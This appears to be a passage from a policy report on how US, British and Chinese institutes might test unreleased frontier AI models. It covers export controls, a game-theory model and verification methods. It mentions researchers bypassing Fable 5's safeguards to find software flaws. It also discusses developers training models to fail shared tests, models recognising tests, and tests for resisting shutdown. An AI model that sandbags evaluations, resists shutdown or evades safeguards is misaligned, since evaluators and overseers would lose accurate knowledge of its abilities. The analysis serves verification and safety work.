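Even if a threat like delisting persuaded Beijing to let foreigners test unreleased models, China might not get to test foreign models in return. The inspections of Huawei and the audit firms were largely one-sided in the same way. Whether such an arrangement could last depends partly on what each government can already see.

### Who sees what today

| Models | American government | Chinese government |
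|---|---|---|
| Unreleased American models | Early access, if the developer agrees | No known access |
| Unreleased Chinese models | No known access | Tests before launch, if the service needs filing |
| Released American models | API access, often with reduced safeguards | API access at most, unless the weights are public |
| Released Chinese models | The weights, if public; otherwise API access | The same, plus what officials can demand from the developer |

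The US government's knowledge of American models has improved since June 2026. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security. Government evaluators will also test the model's safeguards, and Anthropic's engineers will work alongside them. The Chinese government's knowledge of Chinese models is incomplete, because companies don't have to file models they use only internally.

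After release, the balance favors Washington, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are not.

### Three one-sided arrangements

One-sided access could take three forms:

- Western governments test unreleased Chinese models, and China sees no unreleased Western ones.
- A multilateral body that includes China tests unreleased Western models, while Chinese models stay closed.
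- Western governments test Chinese models after release and give China nothing in return.

The only one-sided access today is the testing of released models. China never agreed to it, but loses almost nothing from it beyond what its developers give up by publishing their weights. CAISI can keep testing Chinese models for as long as the developers publish the weights.

Western testers would need consent from the developer, and probably from Beijing, to test unreleased Chinese models. If a multilateral body did the testing, the United States would give more than it got, and its conduct in 2026 suggests it would find this hard to accept.

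### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defense. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either version. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality.

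The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If so, the directive kept foreigners from using an American model for something a Chinese model could already do.

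Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 license requirement on June 26. In a June 30 letter, he told Anthropic that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed licenses, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and didn't have to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

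No court ruled on whether the directive was lawful, so the department could issue another like it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

A foreign government testing either model in June would have lost access overnight. As worded, the letter applied equally to British and Chinese evaluators. A multilateral tester would need some protection against this, since its staff would mostly be foreigners and a single letter could interrupt its work.

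### Chinese models and the American testing framework

In August the administration settled on a framework for testing AI models' hacking ability that leaves out Chinese models. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the details come from people who attended or heard about an August 4 briefing for AI companies.

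According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national security risk", but clearly defines neither term. It covers only American models, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). Officials told the companies that Chinese open-weight models would not need government testing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (2026).

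This mostly follows from how the scheme works, though it sounds like a concession to China. Developers volunteer their models before release because they want to stay on good terms with the American government. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". American open-weight models are exempt too. If Ramkumar is right, a closed Chinese model such as ERNIE 5.0 would also fall outside the framework because its developer isn't American.

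The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the briefing said they were considering adding open-weight models. The Chinese news site Guancha noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the exemption as applying only "for the present".

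The framework doesn't stop CAISI from testing Chinese models after release, but it offers Chinese developers no obvious way to volunteer an unreleased model. A developer that wanted to do so would have to approach CAISI or the British institute directly.

The framework also gives "trusted partners" early access to American models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know who these partners were. Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. If Washington hasn't decided whether its allies qualify, it is unlikely to include China soon.

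### Whether Washington could lawfully offer reciprocity

The American government doesn't own the models it tests, so it would need a developer's agreement to give Chinese testers access. It could not count on that agreement, since the leading American developers don't even sell their chatbots in mainland China.

For API access, the main legal question is whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. BIS had long held that it doesn't if the foreigner only uses software on an American server and can't download it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The June letter instead treated API access as a controlled release of the model.

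Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called that reading "a considerable stretch", because a user never sees the model's weights or code. The department could answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the essay notes that American rules on showing technology to foreigners inside the country don't cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

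A BIS rule that took effect on November 19 narrows the older position without overturning it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The rule requires a license for advanced chips going into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million points on BIS's chip performance scale, or roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which is far more than an ordinary API test would use.

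The same rule could cause more trouble for a multilateral tester. It requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American-owned users, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil belong to WAICO, which would probably need a US license to equip a testing center in any of them with American chips.

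The November rule also abolished the only American export control written specifically for model weights. The Biden administration had introduced it in January 2025 for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials were to refuse licenses in most cases, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the control in May 2025. It was still legally in force a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency. MOFCOM had proposed a control with the same threshold a month before the November rule.

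An American developer still couldn't safely send unreleased weights to Beijing. Access to weights is probably a release of technology even under the Harvard Law Review essay's narrower reading, and the Commerce Department can tell any company by letter that it needs a license. In June the department cited, among other reasons, the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. That risk would be a much better argument against keeping a copy of the weights in Beijing than it was against API access for the whole world.

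The US government could probably offer API access lawfully if a developer agreed, because the department that might require a license could also issue one. The results of American tests would be harder to share because the benchmark behind the new framework is classified. Officials would have to declassify the results or test the model in another way.

The political obstacles look larger than the legal ones. In April, the White House announced measures to stop Chinese developers from extracting the abilities of American models, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Giving Chinese testers early API access would create another opportunity for such extraction. In October, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China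 on AI safety* (2026). Bessent's remark in November about exchanging best practices for testing suggests that the administration hasn't ruled out all cooperation, but that would be much easier than giving each other access to models.

### The arrangement as a repeated game

A simple game-theory example helps explain why one-sided access is hard to sustain. Suppose two governments each decide, for every new generation of AI models, whether to let the other's testers examine their models before release. The table shows what one government gains in a single round.

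| | The other side opens | The other side stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| This side opens | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| This side stays closed | T = 5 | P = 1 |

T, the "temptation", is the payoff for seeing the other side's models while showing none. R, the "reward", is what each side gets when both give access. P, the "punishment", is what each gets when neither does. S, the "sucker's payoff", is what a side gets when it gives access and receives none in return. The numbers are illustrative, and the argument depends only on the order T > R > P > S.

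If the governments play this prisoner's dilemma only once, each does better by staying closed, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other opens, and 1 instead of 0 if the other stays closed. Both therefore stay closed and get 1, although each would get 3 if both opened.

Repetition can change the result. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the future, so that a point in the next round is worth δ points now. Suppose that each side opens its models until the other closes, and then stays closed forever. A government that keeps its models open gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it closes, it gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Staying open is at least as good when

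δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these numbers, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. At exactly one half, staying open and closing are both worth 6 points. A government that expects to lose power soon, or thinks the next model will decide the whole competition, may put less weight than that on the future, and mutual access would then break down.

The same threat can't sustain one-sided access. The open side gets S in every round and could get P by closing, so to stay open it needs an outside benefit of at least P − S per round, which is 1 here. It could gain something, such as easier sales abroad, or avoid a penalty, such as delisting. If the benefit arrives one round after the access, it must be at least (P − S)/δ, or 2 when δ is one half.

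Even a benefit of P − S may be too little. That is the minimum if the open side's only alternative is for both sides to close. If the open side could get mutual access by threatening to close, it would be giving up R instead of P by accepting one-sided access, and would want a benefit of at least R − S, or 3.

A government might still open alone for a while if it expected the other to follow. Suppose it gets S for n rounds and R in every round after that. This is at least as good as mutual closure if δⁿ ≥ (P − S)/(R − S). The threshold here is one third, so the government could wait up to ten rounds if δ were 0.9, but only one if δ were 0.5. One-sided access could be a reasonable first step toward reciprocity, but only for a government that is patient and confident the other side will follow.

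### Where the game is too simple

In the game, one side's access comes mainly at the other's expense, but some safety findings help both. If testers find a jailbreak and the developer fixes it before launch, users in every country are safer. Suppose each side's decision to open gives both sides an extra point. T becomes 6, R becomes 5, P stays at 1 and S rises to 1. Mutual access then requires each side to put a weight of only one fifth on the future, and a side that opens alone loses nothing compared with mutual closure. If each decision to open gave both sides more than 2 extra points, each side would do best to open its models whatever the other did.

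That description is reasonable for tests of jailbreaks or loss of control but fits hacking tests poorly, because a tester that learns how to break into real systems may prefer to keep the method secret.

Hidden cheating makes mutual access harder to sustain. A developer could give testers a weaker version of its model and keep the strongest for its own government, and the testers might never know. If q is the chance that they notice in each round, the required weight on the future becomes (T − R)/(T − R + q(R − P)). When q is one quarter, the weight rises from one half to four fifths. Testers can also wrongly suspect cheating, for example when a model does unexpectedly badly. If the penalty is permanent withdrawal, one such mistake would end the arrangement, so real governments would probably want a way to investigate first and a milder penalty.

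The two sides also wouldn't value access equally. CAISI estimates that Chinese models are several months behind American ones, so Washington would probably give more than it received. Washington can also test released Chinese models for free, which makes mutual closure less bad for it. If that raises P, its payoff from mutual closure, from 1 to 2, the weight it must put on the future rises to two thirds. If P were higher than R, its payoff from mutual access, no weight would be enough.

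One-sided access could end quickly. If Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models, Washington would lose much of its ability to examine them without giving anything in return, and would have more reason to trade for access. A narrower gap in ability between Chinese and American models would also make access to the Chinese ones more valuable to American testers.

Finally, access also depends on the developers, who own the models. They want sales, secrecy and predictable rules, which don't always fit their government's strategy. When OpenAI agreed in June to release its GPT-5.6 models first to partners vetted by Washington, it said that this process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to RANE. Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. A Chinese company might likewise want a foreign test for the sake of its overseas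 customers, even if Beijing saw the test only as a loss of leverage.

### Why it might last

One-sided access seems most likely to last when the open side gives up very little, as when a developer offers API access shortly before publishing the weights. In the game, the payoff from opening alone (S) would then be only slightly below the payoff when neither side opens (P), and a small commercial benefit would make up the difference.

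Washington could create such a benefit. According to Axios, the administration considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. If a later order exempted models that had passed a test before release from these conditions, Chinese developers would have a continuing reason to submit models for testing. Beijing tolerated foreign inspection of Huawei and the audit firms for years in return for roughly this kind of benefit.

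The side receiving access would have strong reason to keep a one-sided arrangement going. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July that talking to China about AI shows Washington where the country is going and where it is succeeding and failing (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument was about dialogue, but a test would show Washington much more than a conversation could.

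There is a similar case for opening American models to a multilateral body. The United States wants other countries to adopt its technology, a goal that BIS (2026) repeated when it announced the November rule. Test results from a body those countries trusted could help American companies win customers there, even if China were a member and submitted none of its own models for testing. Nothing suggests that the administration has considered this.

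### Why it probably wouldn't

Chu also asked whether Washington wanted to give up the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A former official would naturally say this to an American audience, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to refuse one-sided tests.

The outside benefit would also have to be reliable, but the US government changed course twice in 2026, on the June directive and on British testing. A Chinese developer that saw only a 50% chance of a promised benefit continuing would need it to be twice as large as one it could count on. The 2020 audit law worked better because Congress wrote the penalty into it.

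If MOFCOM adopts its export list, Beijing could also use its control over developers' weights to bargain for access to American models, so it will have less reason to accept payment for one-sided access. The Huawei and audit arrangements are weaker precedents here, because Beijing had little use for the source code of British products or the working papers of American auditors, but would very much like to see an unreleased American model.

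A multilateral body that tested only Western models would have difficulty keeping Washington's support. Congress would see China gaining early knowledge of American capabilities while giving nothing in return, and each new accusation of distillation would strengthen the case for ending the arrangement. American developers could also refuse to take part.

These objections are weakest for a short API test of a model whose weights will soon be public. For stronger models that stay private, Beijing would be giving Washington information it couldn't otherwise get, and would probably want access of similar value in return.

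## Forms of access that both sides' rules might allow

The US and China could negotiate an exchange of access through the official AI dialogue they set up in 2026. So far they have agreed in writing only to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for incidents. But Chinese rules seem to leave room for several kinds of testing, some of which don't require either side to show the other a model.

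### The dialogue and the incident channel

China announced the dialogue after the two presidents met in Beijing in May, but the United States issued no matching statement at first, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice premier for economic policy, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

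The first session took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This could help with testing, because MOFCOM speaks for China in those consultations and also administers the export list. But a quarrel over tariffs could halt the AI talks too.

The written terms date from Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the two sides would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House published similar terms but called the technology "super intelligence".

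A week after the visit, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described the alert channel as something Washington would propose. In mid-November, neither government had said publicly what counts as an incident or who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government could use the channel to pass on an alarming result, but the channel wouldn't give testers access to a model.

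Testing before release came up only in Bessent's speech in New York on November 10, which Reuters reported. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices, but that was Washington's hope, and China's summary of the September agreement doesn't mention testing. CAISI could also explain its testing methods without showing anyone a model.

The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 added little on this subject. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for closer communication on AI's security risks and says AI must always remain under human control. Trump lists super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should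 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work.

It isn't clear whether the November exchange took place. In a November 24 column on the Caixin website, Gilad Abiri still described it as due that month. Abiri argued that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

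### API access for a limited time

If the talks did get that far, the simplest arrangement would be to let foreign testers use an unreleased model over the internet for a few weeks. It might work like this:

1. The developer and the institute agree on the dates, the subjects, the number of queries and who may see the results.
2. The developer chooses the version to test and gives the institute a digital fingerprint of its weights. This is a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
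3. The testers send their prompts from abroad and score the answers.
4. The developer sees the findings first and has time to fix problems.
5. After the launch, the testers repeat some of the questions on the public version.

A high score on a hacking test would be good evidence that the model can hack, since a weak model can't easily fake a working attack. A low score would be much weaker evidence that it can't, because the developer could connect the testers to a weaker model or train the model to fail at certain tasks. The testers couldn't detect either trick from the fingerprint unless they could later examine the weights. High scores are more informative than low ones in every arrangement where the host controls the model.

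Testing before the launch shows the testers what the model can do, but it also shows the developer the testers' questions. The testers could ask their less sensitive questions before the launch and the rest after the weights are published, but then the most important results would come too late to affect the release.

### Foreign testers on the developer's premises

Foreign testers could learn much more by visiting a developer in Beijing than by using its model through an API. Both governments would first approve the testers, and the developer would agree in writing to which records they could see. The testers would then put their questions to the model on the developer's machines, which would have no outside connection, and the developer would check their notes before they left.

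The testers could read the model's unedited reasoning, which might show whether it had failed a task or deliberately avoided it. They could also ask the developer to retrain a copy on a few examples of the task. If the score then jumped, the model probably had the ability all along, which an API test can't normally reveal.

A host could still stage the visit. It could prepare a special version of the model, coach its engineers, or leave out a stronger model kept elsewhere (MiniMax, for example, has an internal model called MIM). The best defense is to let the testers choose what to inspect at short notice, as British officials did when they picked one software component at Huawei's Shanghai site. The testers should also watch the developer compute the model file's fingerprint and load that same file.

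The developer risks revealing its training methods to the visiting testers. The testers reveal their questions to their hosts, who can also see which answers worry them and what they check next. A Western government might refuse to send its best specialists in biological weapons or hacking to Beijing, where Chinese intelligence would take an interest in them.

### Foreign tests run by Chinese evaluators

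A foreign institute could send its tests to China, so that no foreigner would need direct access to the model. The institute would supply the questions, scoring rules and any software needed. A Chinese evaluator would run the tests and return the scores, perhaps with a sample of the model's answers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology could probably do this, since it has already tested code-writing models for similar dangers.

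The institute could check the evaluator's competence by asking it to run the same tests on Kimi K3, whose weights are public. If the institute measured 40% on K3 and the evaluator reported 22%, they probably set up the test differently. If both got about 40%, the institute could trust the evaluator's setup more, but it still couldn't be sure the evaluator had reported the unreleased model's score honestly.

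The evaluator might give the developer the test questions beforehand, or officials might tell the evaluator to leave out a bad result. Even an honest evaluator might not try very hard to get a dangerous answer from a national champion's model.

This arrangement reverses the usual balance of secrecy, because the foreign side gives away complete tests while the Chinese side reveals a few numbers. That seems acceptable for tests of whether a model resists being shut down, because the questions aren't dangerous in themselves. A government would be much less willing to send detailed questions about making a pathogen, which might help someone make one.

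### The same tests on each side's own models

In a more equal version, American or British evaluators would test a Western model and Chinese evaluators would test a Chinese one. The two sides would then exchange results without giving each other access to the models. They would agree on the questions, the number of attempts allowed and the tools the models may use.

The two sides would also have to ensure that neither could change its results after seeing the other's. Each side could put its results in a file and first send only the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. Once both fingerprints had arrived, they would exchange the files. If a side had changed its results in the meantime, its file would no longer match the fingerprint it had sent. This method would not detect results that were already false when the fingerprints were sent.

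If both governments were honest, each would learn roughly how capable the other's next models were and whether they had similar weaknesses. Either side could mislead the other by testing an older model, giving the model too little time, or making up the scores. Both sides would reveal the same kinds of information, which fits Beijing's language about equality and reciprocity. Washington would still need an American developer's consent, but it would be asking the company to share a few scores with China instead of a model.

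### Joint tests of open-weight models

The least risky arrangement uses only models that anyone can download. Teams from both countries would choose, say, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, check that both teams had the same weights for each model, and run the same tests separately. If their scores differed, they would compare settings until they found the cause. The dispute over how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged shows why such work is needed.

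The teams could also test each other's skill. One team would secretly train a copy of a public model to hide an ability, then give it to the other team with several unaltered copies. If the second team couldn't find the altered copy, its methods probably wouldn't catch a real developer doing the same thing.

Neither side could easily mislead the other about the models, since both hold the weights. A team might keep its best methods to itself, and each team would learn something about the other's skill. The tests wouldn't directly show whether an unreleased model is dangerous, but they would produce a method that both sides accept for use in the other four arrangements.

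This arrangement also has the most support from specialists on US-China relations. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on loss of control and on models that behave differently when they recognize a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers methods of testing for dangerous abilities one of the most valuable things the two countries could share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also found that shared protocols and methods of verification are suitable for work between rivals.

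### Three ways to check a claim

Even if the two sides work on methods together, each still needs a way to trust results from a model it can't see. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors, takes up this problem. The nonprofit Safe AI Forum published it on November 24, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. The paper examines how governments can turn general goals into claims concrete enough to check. For example, "This model is safe" is too vague, but evaluators could confirm or refute the claim that "the model with this fingerprint solved fewer than 20 of these 200 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each."

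The paper discusses three complementary ways to check such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing, and discussion with governments and industry. Other work on verification helps show what each approach could involve and how close it is to use.

Oversight relies on people and institutions, such as auditors, inspectors and employees who report wrongdoing. It is the most mature method because governments have long used it for weapons and company accounts. China has accepted it for audit papers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that developers' own reports can't replace outside oversight. Of the five arrangements, visits to the developer's premises depend most on oversight.

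Proof-based methods use mathematics to show that a result is genuine without revealing the data behind it. An essay on the national security site Lawfare describes how one side could run an agreed program on its private data and let the other confirm that the right program ran on the right data. In an exchange of test results, the private data would be the model's weights. Fingerprints and sealed results take little computing and are ready to use. Fully proving that a model with trillions of parameters gave a particular answer is much harder, because producing the proof usually takes far more computing than producing the answer.

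The idea has some support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University website, Dong calls for rigorous evaluation before release and says cryptography can already prove some facts to outsiders without exposing a model's weights. Cryptography can prove narrow facts, such as which version of a model ran, but it doesn't yet offer a practical way to prove that a huge model is harmless.

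Infrastructure-based methods depend on the machines that run the model. Some chips can already sign a record of the software they are running, which a tester could compare with the agreed version. But the host owns the machines, and a government with time and physical access might be able to forge the record. Washington would hesitate to trust a record signed by a Huawei chip, and Beijing might suspect that an American chip was sending out more information than agreed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements, while others would need major investment.

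### An example with a 2.5-trillion-parameter model

Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute asks to test an unreleased Chinese model with 2.5 trillion parameters, eight weeks before its launch. The developer plans to offer the model online first and publish its weights a month later. The institute wants to know whether the model can help with cyberattacks and whether it resists human control.

None of the five arrangements seems to need its own filing, because a private test for one institute isn't a public service. The developer would still be wise to tell the CAC about the test.

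The model is over the size limit in MOFCOM's draft export list, so sending its weights to London would probably require registration now and a license if the list takes effect unchanged. All five arrangements avoid those requirements by keeping the unreleased weights in China, but technical explanations and certain hacking tools could still count as exports.

Finally, the developer checks what information would leave China. Scores and the model's ordinary answers are easy to send, but chat logs, training records and details of undisclosed software flaws are harder. The table shows the probable result for each arrangement.

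| Arrangement | Filing | Export rules | Data rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access for three weeks | Passes | Passes; unclear for hacking tools if the draft list takes effect | Passes for ordinary answers; stops for undisclosed software flaws |
| Foreign testers on the premises | Probably passes | Passes for running the model; may need approval if engineers explain training methods | Passes if only scores leave; may need approval for logs and training records |
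| Foreign tests, Chinese evaluators | Passes | Passes | Passes if only scores and ordinary answers leave |
| Same tests on each side's own models | Passes | Passes | Probably passes; worth asking whether the results count as important data |
| Joint tests of open-weight models | Passes | Stops for this model until its weights are public; passes for public models | Passes |

The entries are interpretations of rules that don't mention foreign testing. They assume that the institute doesn't count as a law enforcement body and that no official stops the test on security grounds.

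For this model, the developer could combine several arrangements. During the first few weeks, the institute and a Chinese evaluator would agree on methods by testing Kimi K3. The institute would then get three weeks of API access and ask the model about known software flaws and simulated networks, so that no information about new flaws would have to cross the border. The institute would hold back questions too sensitive for the developer's logs until the weights were released. The developer would have about two weeks to fix any problems before the launch.

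British and American rules could be a bigger obstacle than Chinese ones in the third and fourth arrangements. An institute can't send classified tests, such as the NSA's hacking benchmark, to Beijing. Export controls might also cover some of the software used in realistic hacking tests. The two sides would probably have to write new tests, which would take time but avoid exposing the ones they rely on at home.

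### Whether exchanged results can be trusted

Under the third and fourth arrangements, a government could lie about the test results. A Chinese evaluator might report that a model had failed a hacking test it had passed, and the British institute would have no way to know. An American evaluator could do the same.

If a model's weights will soon be public, the other side can later check the evaluator's results, and an evaluator that expects this has good reason to be honest. For example, the evaluator could send a fingerprint of the weights and a sealed record of the model's answers to 500 tasks a month before the developer publishes the weights. If the evaluator had falsified 50 of those answers, a random sample of 30 tasks to rerun would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. Models can answer differently on each run, so the two sides would have to fix the settings or compare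 several runs before accusing anyone.

The check doesn't work for models that stay private, which are likely to be the most capable ones. Proofs might eventually help, but a proof shows only that a particular model produced a result, not that the company has no stronger model. Inspectors, whistleblowers or foreign intelligence services might find out about a stronger model, but none is certain to.

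Unverified test results still have some value. A Chinese developer would have little reason to tell foreign officials that its model could attack a power grid if it couldn't, unless it wanted the publicity. Western governments could therefore take reports of dangerous capabilities seriously while being cautious about reports that a model is safe.

### Whether shared tests teach the other side what to hide

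A developer that knows the questions could train its model to fail them. The model would seem harmless in the test but could still do the same tasks if they were worded differently. The developer might also use a shared hacking test to train a model to hack better, so a Western government that shared its test could end up improving the ability it was worried about.

One answer is for the foreign institute to write 400 questions of similar difficulty, share a random 200, and use the others after the model's release. If the model solved 30% of the shared questions and 60% of the hidden ones, the developer had probably trained it to do badly on the shared set, because with 200 questions in each set, luck alone would rarely produce a gap of more than ten points. The institute would only discover this after the release.

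The institute could also share its testing methods without sharing the questions. It might explain how it gets a model to perform as well as it can, or how it detects that a model has recognized a test. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, favors checking narrow claims while keeping both the weights and the evaluation questions private. But even a general method shows a developer what the testers look for. The developer could train its model to avoid a whole category of tasks, and hidden questions from that category wouldn't reveal that it had done so.

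For this reason, hacking and biological weapons seem poor subjects for a first exchange. Tests for loss of control are more suitable, because a developer needs to know if its own model ignores instructions to shut down. It might want to hide the problem from customers and regulators, but it would still have to fix it.

### Whether the talks can produce a test

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control wasn't a suitable model for the talks yet, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. His reasoning weighs against making an inspection treaty the first goal, but joint tests of public models could supply some of the missing data.

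The absence of companies is a more immediate problem. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system lacked private-sector involvement. Governments can discuss testing on their own, but to arrange a test of an unreleased model they need the company that owns it. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes subgroups that would include technical officials and industry representatives. Such a subgroup could settle practical details that trade negotiators probably know little about, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task.

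The dialogue could also support work that no developer would do alone. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. It also wants national AI institutes to build the technical capacity for this together.
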